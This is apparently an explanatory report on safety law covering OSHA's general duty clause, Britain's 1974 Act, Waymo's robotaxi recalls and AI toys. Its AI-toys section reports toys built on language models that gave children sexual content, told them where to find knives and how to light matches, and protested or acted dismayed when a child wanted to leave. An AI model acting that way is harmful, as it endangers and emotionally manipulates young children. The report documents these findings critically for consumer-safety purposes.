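The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes standards for particular hazards and inspects workplaces. Section 5(a)(1) of the Act, the general duty clause, requires employers to provide a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications*, by Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, describes the clause as OSHA's catch-all for serious, recognised hazards that no specific standard addresses.

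To uphold a citation, OSHA has to prove four things:

1. A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible way existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The fourth element puts the burden of proof on OSHA, which must identify a precaution that would have worked. In Britain the burden falls on the employer, who must show that there was no such precaution it could reasonably have taken.

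Extreme heat is well known to kill workers, but there is still no federal heat standard, so OSHA relies on the clause. According to J. J. Keller's *OSHA Construction Agency Rule List* (2026), OSHA began work on a standard in 2021, published a proposal in 2024 and expects to finish in October 2027. Seven states have issued their own protections. The clause has been a weak substitute for a standard. In 2019 the commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations threw out one against A.H. Sturgill, a roofing company. A 60-year-old temporary worker had collapsed on his first day on a hot roof and later died, but the commission held that OSHA had not proved that the conditions were a hazard under the clause.

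### SeaWorld and the proposal to narrow the clause

The best-known recent case on the clause arose after a killer whale called Tilikum drowned Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida, in 2010. OSHA cited SeaWorld for letting trainers work close to the whales during performances without barriers or a minimum distance. SeaWorld argued that it had trained its staff to manage the danger and that contact with the whales was part of its business.

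In *SeaWorld v Perez* (2014) a federal appeals court upheld the citation by two votes to one. The majority found ample evidence that SeaWorld recognised the hazard, including its own reports of earlier incidents and the special precautions it already took with Tilikum. An employer that investigates a danger and writes it down therefore gives OSHA evidence for the second element. OSHA can also rely on what the rest of the industry knows, which limits the advantage of staying ignorant, but industry knowledge is of little help when the employer is the first to use a new technology.

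Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought Congress had not authorised OSHA to decide how much danger performers and athletes may accept, and pointed out that OSHA's reasoning could apply to tackling in American football or speeding in motor racing.

On 1 July 2025 OSHA adopted much of this view in a proposed rule, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*. Safety+Health's *In deregulation push, OSHA publishes one final rule and 25 proposed rules* traces the proposal to Kavanaugh's dissent and later developments in constitutional law. Under the proposal, employers would not have to remove a hazard under the clause if the activity that creates it is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation and nobody could eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or banning the activity.

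Lawyers who advise employers disagree about how much the proposal would change. Ogletree Deakins argues that it affects only a small set of risky professions and that its critics have misunderstood it. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) notes that the reasoning could extend to any occupation with inherent risks. The broader reading seems more realistic in the long run, because employers in many trades could describe their most dangerous task as integral to the job. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule* and Public Citizen's *Comments to OSHA on Proposed Interpretation of General Duty Clause* both oppose any such limit.

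The proposal was still pending in the summer of 2026. The comment period ended on 1 November 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the government's July 2026 agenda kept the proposal at the proposed-rule stage and listed a public hearing on it for August. But *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules*, which OSHA's head, Keeling (2026), sent to participants on 10 August, lists four hearings, none of them on the general duty clause.

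### Hazards that nobody has recognised

The American clause does not cover a hazard that neither the employer nor its industry has recognised. OSHA can write a standard for such a hazard once it has evidence, but it cannot punish an employer for failing to look for hazards. Limiting the duty to "recognized" hazards gives employers fair warning, which matters in a law that names no hazards, but it means the clause does little to protect the first workers who face a new danger.

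The British duties contain no such word and, read literally, cover every risk, but the courts have read them more narrowly. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that the Act is directed at material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. An employer facing an unforeseeable hazard could argue that the risk was not material or, under section 40, that nobody can take reasonable precautions against something unknown. Section 6 now explicitly exempts makers of equipment where the circumstances "could not reasonably be foreseen".

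In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case under an older law with the same "reasonably practicable" wording, liability depended heavily on what people knew at the time. Workers in knitting factories had lost some of their hearing after years in noise of 85 to 90 decibels, when official guidance set a limit of 90. The Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that "safe" meant safe by the standards of the day, and that an ordinary employer could rely on the guidance until the end of the 1980s. Two larger employers that understood the danger sooner were liable from an earlier date.

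Neither British nor American workplace law does much about a hazard that nobody could have found. They differ over hazards that nobody has found yet but that a competent search would reveal. An American employer who hasn't looked can say that the hazard was unrecognised. A British employer must carry out a risk assessment, and if it skips the search it will struggle to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. British equipment makers also have an explicit duty to do research. Many hazards of learning systems are of this kind, since developers could discover them with more testing but cannot say in advance what the tests will find. The difficult question is then how much testing is reasonably practicable, and the *Edwards* calculation is not much use without at least a rough idea of the risk.

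### Did the Act save lives?

When the Act became law, more than 650 people a year died in accidents at work in Britain, according to Elliott and Appleby. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) puts the provisional figure for 2025/26 at 126, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. This is the lowest number on record outside the pandemic years. Recorded deaths have fallen by about 80%, and the true fall is larger because employers did not have to report the deaths of self-employed workers until 1981.

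The usual objection is that Britain closed its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over the same period, so fewer people do dangerous work. The mix of jobs does matter. HSE (2026) gives a death rate of 8.09 per 100,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing, about 22 times the average. At these rates, if one worker in a hundred moved from an average job into this sector, the national death rate would rise by about a fifth. HSE also warns that the mix of industries strongly affects comparisons between England, Scotland and Wales.

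The timing suggests that the mix of jobs is only part of the explanation. Deaths fell from 495 in 1981 to 217 in 2005/06. Most of the pits had closed by then, yet deaths fell by another 42%, to 126. But better machinery, better medical care and the detailed regulations that governments kept making under the Act may also have helped. Smith and colleagues could isolate the effect of the lighter standard by comparing lighter fires started by younger and older children. A law that covered nearly every workplace at once has no equally good comparison group. The Act probably saved many lives, but the figures can't show how many.

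The figures for workplace deaths also provide little evidence about unfamiliar hazards. In 2025/26, five kinds of accident caused around 80% of the deaths. Falls from a height were the most common, followed over the past five years by accidents involving moving objects and moving vehicles. People knew about all of these dangers long before 1974. The general duty may have achieved a lot by making employers take known dangers more seriously, but that is different from discovering new ones.

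The record on slow-acting hazards is worse. The accident figures exclude disease, and HSE estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number of workers who die in accidents. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in 2024, many of whom had breathed in the fibres before the 1980s. Much of this exposure predates the Act or its early enforcement, so the duty can't fairly be blamed for all of it. But when harm takes decades to appear, a workplace can seem safe for years, and the evidence comes too late to protect the people exposed.

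### AI in British workplaces

In its statement on AI, HSE explains that the same duties apply whatever technology an employer uses, because the 1974 Act sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. An employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also oversees the safety of AI built into machinery and other products for use at work.

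The duty already covers a wide range of systems. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 cases, which found companies using or developing AI to maintain equipment, manage safety, control vehicles and industrial plant, and monitor workers. Monitoring can itself create hazards. At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill of the union Unite complained of excessive AI monitoring in workplaces he had visited. According to the British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*, HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, replied that such monitoring was not "Big Brother" unless employers used it for more than safety. Her example was a system that detects when a worker steps out of a safe area.

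HSE's approach rests on Robens's principle that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. With AI, the knowledge needed to control a risk is often split between two companies. A company that buys a warehouse robot knows its own aisles and staff, but the supplier trained the software and may change it with an update. Section 6 should help, but only with risks the supplier has noticed. It requires suppliers to provide safety information and revise it when they learn of a serious risk. However, Parliament wrote the section for physical equipment and substances, and it is unclear how far it covers software sold separately.

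HSE acknowledges that benchmarks for the safe use of AI are still developing, and it hopes eventually to treat AI risk like any other. For 2026/27 it plans new guidance on how the law applies. HSE will also investigate how human performance in high-hazard industries changes when staff hand over some of their thinking to AI.

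## Waymo's robotaxi recalls

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops its driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service, whereas the supplier of a warehouse robot hands its software to another company to use. Waymo can therefore watch how every car behaves and update them all within days. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in 15 US metropolitan areas, and they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But Waymo filed five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and its problems with school buses and closed freeway lanes continued after it installed fixes.

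### Defects and "unreasonable" risk

In Britain and the EU, a public authority must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. These standards cover things like brakes, lights, seat belts and crash protection, but not driving decisions, because their drafters assumed that a licensed human would be driving. A robotaxi can therefore meet every federal standard and still drive past a stopped school bus. In its recall filings, Waymo left blank the space for naming the standard that a vehicle breaches.

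NHTSA relies instead on its power over defects. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it and fix it free of charge. Federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, without listing the hazards. The power therefore works much like a general safety duty, except that it mostly applies after the vehicle is on the road.

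The government's power over vehicle defects is also easier to use than its equivalent power over consumer products. In a 1975 case about pickup truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, without identifying the engineering fault. This suits learning systems, since engineers often cannot say which part of a model produced a mistake. In the Leachco case, by contrast, the judge looked for something wrong with the cushion compared with similar products.

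NHTSA learns about possible defects from complaints, news reports and crash reports. A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, the most serious ones within days. If the agency sees a worrying pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a longer engineering analysis and then to a demand for a recall. A maker that refuses can force NHTSA to hold a hearing and defend its order in court. Most makers recall voluntarily before that point, and they must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect exists. If the problem continues after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query into whether the remedy was good enough.

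The word "recall" is a little misleading for software, because the cars don't go back to a garage and Waymo has sometimes installed the update before filing the recall.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the release, which most cars received in mid-September, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

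The engineers had changed the predictions but not the feature, so they had no obvious reason to check how the cars behaved around school buses in particular.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its other side while children were getting off. WXIA, a local television station, broadcast a video of the incident, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

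NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason and counts one incident, with none reported by the manufacturer. The crash reporting order did not apply because there was no crash. However, the investigators noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

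Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. The Austin district had good evidence because its buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally, but public bodies already film few other hazards of driverless cars.

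Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It set no interim limit on driving near school buses, although the Austin school district had asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

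The violations continued after earlier updates. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the district counted five in November and another on 1 December. In a letter that Government Technology quotes, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

One later case had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading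 Student Passengers* (2026). The report adds that five other vehicles, all driven by humans, also passed the bus that morning.

The November update could not have prevented this mistake. Waymo described the defect in its recall as a particular error in how the software set its priorities, and may well have corrected that error. But parents and schools wanted the cars to stop for buses, whatever had caused them to drive past. Describing a defect narrowly makes it easier to fix and to mark as fixed, but leaves more ways for the same outcome to happen again.

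On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the software fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

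### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads, where a driverless car could lose control.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, changing its maps and adding weather controls to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the fix.

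This recall shows how Waymo can make its cars safer without knowing how to fix the software. A car that avoids flood-prone roads in heavy rain does not need to judge how deep the water is. However, the restriction depends on accurate forecasts and maps, and it would not protect against a burst water main flooding a road on a dry day.

### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

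NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus defect because in both cases the software badly ranked two things the car had to avoid. Engineers can change the ranking, but they have to test it in many other situations, because software that gives too much priority to not crossing a line of cones might stop the car in fast traffic.

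Waymo filed the recall in June for 3,871 vehicles. Its updates helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July.

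Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, however, three more cars entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had more direct power than NHTSA because driverless cars need a state permit to operate in California. The DMV cited a group of three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a Waymo that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned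 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. This puts the burden of proof on the company, much as section 40 of Britain's 1974 Act puts it on employers, whereas NHTSA would have had to build a case that the remedy was inadequate. The state's ban covers only the roads where the problem occurred. Waymo still operates on ordinary streets and provides over half a million trips a week across all its cities.

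Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other cities too, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The first, 26E086, concerns the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. It had no permanent remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

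The second recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to know whether the update has worked.

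The usual difficulty in a recall is reaching the affected products, as it was when the Rock 'n Play had to be removed from homes and nurseries. Waymo, however, reached every affected car in under two weeks each time it had an update to install. NHTSA's reporting system is better suited to recalls where products are hard to reach. It requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, mainly to track how many vehicles have received the remedy. For a robotaxi fleet that figure is soon 100%, and it doesn't measure whether the remedy works.

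### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. According to its latest figures, which Potter cites, its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury.

Researchers at Waymo, led by Kristofer Kusano, explained the method in a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The paper covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They counted Waymo's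 crashes regardless of fault, including those in which a human driver ran into a waiting Waymo.

They also raised the human injury figures, because people do not report every crash to the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so correcting for them means multiplying the police figure by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47. If Waymo's current 82% reduction includes the same adjustment, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74%. That would understate Waymo's advantage, because Waymo has to report minor crashes that a human driver might not, but even 74% is a large improvement.

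A more serious criticism is that Waymo assesses its own safety. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, provides a partial check. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Another criticism is that the human average includes old cars without modern safety features. When the study compared Waymo only with recent models of human-driven cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

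The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis would prevent by replacing ordinary drivers, but it is less useful for deciding whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on city streets is strong, and none of these criticisms seems serious enough to overturn that conclusion. The evidence for freeways is much thinner. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025 and has since suspended them twice.

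### How a safer car can have new hazards

Suppose robotaxis would injure 18 people over a distance in which human drivers would injure 100. The 18 might include five construction workers struck behind a line of cones, where human drivers would have struck only one. The robotaxis would be much safer overall but five times as dangerous to the workers, who don't benefit from the taxi rides.

The numbers for the workers are invented, and no Waymo car injured a worker in the incidents behind the recalls, but the pattern is realistic. Automated driving removes drunk driving, a major cause of road deaths, but the software can make mistakes that sober people rarely make. Because Waymo's cars share their software, thousands could make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one human driver misreading a line of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. Seven Waymo cars entered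 the Bay Area construction lanes on a single day.

Waymo's cars also meet new situations in new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's expansion to a stream of events that its cars have no set way to handle. Some earlier recalls also followed events of this kind. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, and again in 2025 after cars hit gates and chains.

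Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. School transport officials estimate that American drivers do this tens of millions of times a year. In Austin, five drivers did it alongside the Waymo car. Comparing Waymo's mistakes with human ones puts the danger in proportion, but it is a weak reason to leave a known error in place when an update could remove it. NHTSA's power applies to particular defects for this reason, so a carmaker with excellent airbags must still replace faulty brakes.

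A good average safety record still matters when the remedy is to take cars off the road. If Waymo stopped all its services until it had solved every problem, many of its passengers would travel in cars that injure people more often. Restricting service only on freeways or flood-prone roads avoids most of that added risk.

### The rule of three

Serious crashes are rare, so a company's cars can drive many miles without revealing much about how often such crashes happen. If the cars have had no serious crashes, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the plausible crash rate.

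Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a fatal crash on every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n miles safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long clean record would be very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which:

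(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If a canteen has served 300 meals without making anyone ill, we can be fairly confident only that it makes fewer than one diner in 100 ill. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 meals are too few to show it.

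US roads had about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2024. If robotaxis drive n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on their death rate is about 3/n. They would therefore need at least 250 million such miles to show that they are at least as safe. NHTSA's early estimates for 2025 put the US death rate closer to 1.1, which raises the requirement to about 273 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 test cars more than a decade.

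Waymo is now in this range. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and at two million miles a week it would have reached about 235 million by mid-November 2026. The true total is probably higher, since the fleet has grown. But the rule of three requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's includes one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the national death rate also includes people who were hit through no fault of their own. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the distance needed at the 2024 rate rises to about 395 million miles. City streets also have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, so a fair comparison for a city taxi would need even more miles.

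Official tests can reveal that a car drives badly, but they cover too few miles to confirm that it drives well. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

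A 50,000-mile test would probably have missed the school bus problem too. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, while its cars drove some 14 million miles. That is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, so the test would have had about a 4% chance of producing even one.

### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same throughout the record, but a software update can change it. Before September 2025, Waymo's cars drove all their miles on software that did not have the school bus defect, so those miles were no evidence that the next release would have it.

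The strictest response would be to restart the count after each release. Waymo's defective software was in wide use for about seven weeks and 14 million miles before the fix began to reach the cars. If nobody had died during that period, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 3/14,000,000, or about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the national rate. A company that updates its software every few weeks could never show this way that any version was safe enough to use.

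Requiring Waymo to gather all its safety evidence again after each update is too strict, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Waymo can rerun old situations in simulation, compare the new version's decisions with the old one's, and send an update to a few cars first. These checks justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence, though there is no agreed way to calculate how much. The EU's AI law lets developers have some planned changes assessed in advance, but the planned change to Waymo's cars had an unintended effect.

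For school buses, the useful measure is how many stopped buses the cars have encountered, since miles driven on streets without buses don't show how the cars behave around them. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. A large fleet could collect that many fairly quickly after each major update. When NHTSA judges a remedy, it could ask for these figures instead of a report that every car has received it. This method works only for hazards that someone has thought to count, and estimating the risk from hazards that nobody has seen yet is much harder.

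### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* regulates the driving itself. The government will authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring or controlling it. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The legal requirement would cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

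Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles that sets out what is acceptable. The Act requires the principles to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that make Britain's roads safer overall. Waymo's crash record suggests that a good robotaxi could meet the second aim, which is about averages. The first is more demanding, because careful and competent drivers, who don't drink before driving and who slow down near schools, are better than average ones.

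The phrase comes from the law on careless driving, where courts use it to judge what a particular driver did on a particular occasion. A motorist who drives into a construction zone can't escape conviction by pointing to 20 years without an accident. If regulators read the principles the same way, a robotaxi company could not use its average safety record to excuse a repeated mistake that a careful person would not make, though it could if they read "level of safety" as an overall crash rate. The Act allows both readings, so which one applies will depend largely on how ministers write the principles.

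An overall comparison would also be difficult. Police and insurers have records of crashes by all drivers, but nobody keeps separate statistics for careful ones. The alternative is to model a careful driver. In 2022 Waymo's researchers simulated 16 situations from real fatal crashes in which a car had to respond to somebody else's mistake. A model of a sober driver who always watches the road avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. But the sample was small, and because it was drawn from crashes that people had already had, a test built this way would not have included a car that passes a school bus to get out of the bus's way.

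British regulators will have more control after authorisation than NHTSA has. Each authorised vehicle must have a company legally responsible for how it drives. Regulators can demand information from that company, fine it, order it to fix problems, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime for the company to withhold safety information or to give false information about safety. With these powers, a British regulator could do nationally what California did on its freeways.

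Most of this is not yet in operation. The government collected evidence on the safety principles between June and September 2025, and on the wider regulations between December 2025 and March 2026. After that, it still had to consult on a draft of the principles and put them before Parliament. It plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

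## AI toys and the missing standard for what a toy says

An AI toy's mistakes are harder to detect than a robotaxi's, which passengers, police and school bus cameras can record. The toy makes its mistakes in conversation, often with a child too young to notice or report them. Most AI toys are stuffed animals or small robots with a microphone and a speaker. The toy sends the child's words over the internet to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and speaks the model's reply. Most of the evidence about what AI toys say comes from consumer groups, journalists and academics who bought a few and talked to them.

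### What testers found

PIRG, an American consumer group, has published its survey of unsafe toys for 40 years and added AI toys in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI toys marketed to children aged 3 to 12. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, some discussed sex in depth, gave advice on where a child could find matches or knives, or acted dismayed when the tester wanted to leave.

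One of the four was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. After PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy from its service for breaking its policies, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys.

In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys, and two did badly. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a $120 panda from GoLabs gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. A plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed to children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the earlier tests.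 Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, so a maker that checked only short conversations could easily have missed the problem.

Other fixes worked better. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, was less likely than before to protest when a tester said goodbye. PIRG was doing work that product safety law expects manufacturers to do, and at least some manufacturers used it.

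PIRG's testers were adults looking for problems, so their results do not show how often a child would hear such responses. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, also tested three toys and found 27% of the responses unsuitable for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That figure depends heavily on what the testers asked. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), which used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, rates the overall risk "unacceptable".

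The Miko 3 was among the toys behind that rating. Its maker now advertises that PIRG found it to have the most consistent safety guardrails. Both verdicts may be right, since the best of seven toys can still be too risky and the tests took place months apart. But they don't much help a parent decide whether to buy one.

Children provoke AI toys too, so an adult's test that involves provoking a toy is fairly close to ordinary play. Researchers at the University of Washington gave three toys from the company Curio to eight children aged 6 to 11. When the toys kept failing to respond well, the children started calling them "ugly" and "evil".

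In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny listed on Amazon and eBay for children aged three and up. According to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026), it gave sexual replies when an adult spoke to it as a young child would. The bunny could also copy a parent's voice, according to its listing. The group found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

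One campaign group's test of one toy is weak evidence about the other 27. But the government said it was "urgently investigating", and Amazon removed the bunny. It was off sale for only about 48 hours, according to another group, Set@16, cited in Mortimer's *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026).

### The Cambridge study of young children

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge studied what happens when young children play normally with one of these toys. Their report came out on 13 March 2026. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre that Gibson co-directs, calls their work the first systematic study of how such toys influence development in children under five.

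The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* says that researchers surveyed people who work with young children, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. The researchers also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation.

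The toy was bad at playing with children. It ignored interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When another child told it to go to sleep, it said that it did not sleep, according to Spichak (2026). When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

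In the most worrying example, a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad." The toy misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot" and wanted to keep the fun going. The researchers thought this might have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. No filter for unsuitable words would catch that reply, because every word in it is suitable for a three-year-old and the reply was wrong only because the child was sad.

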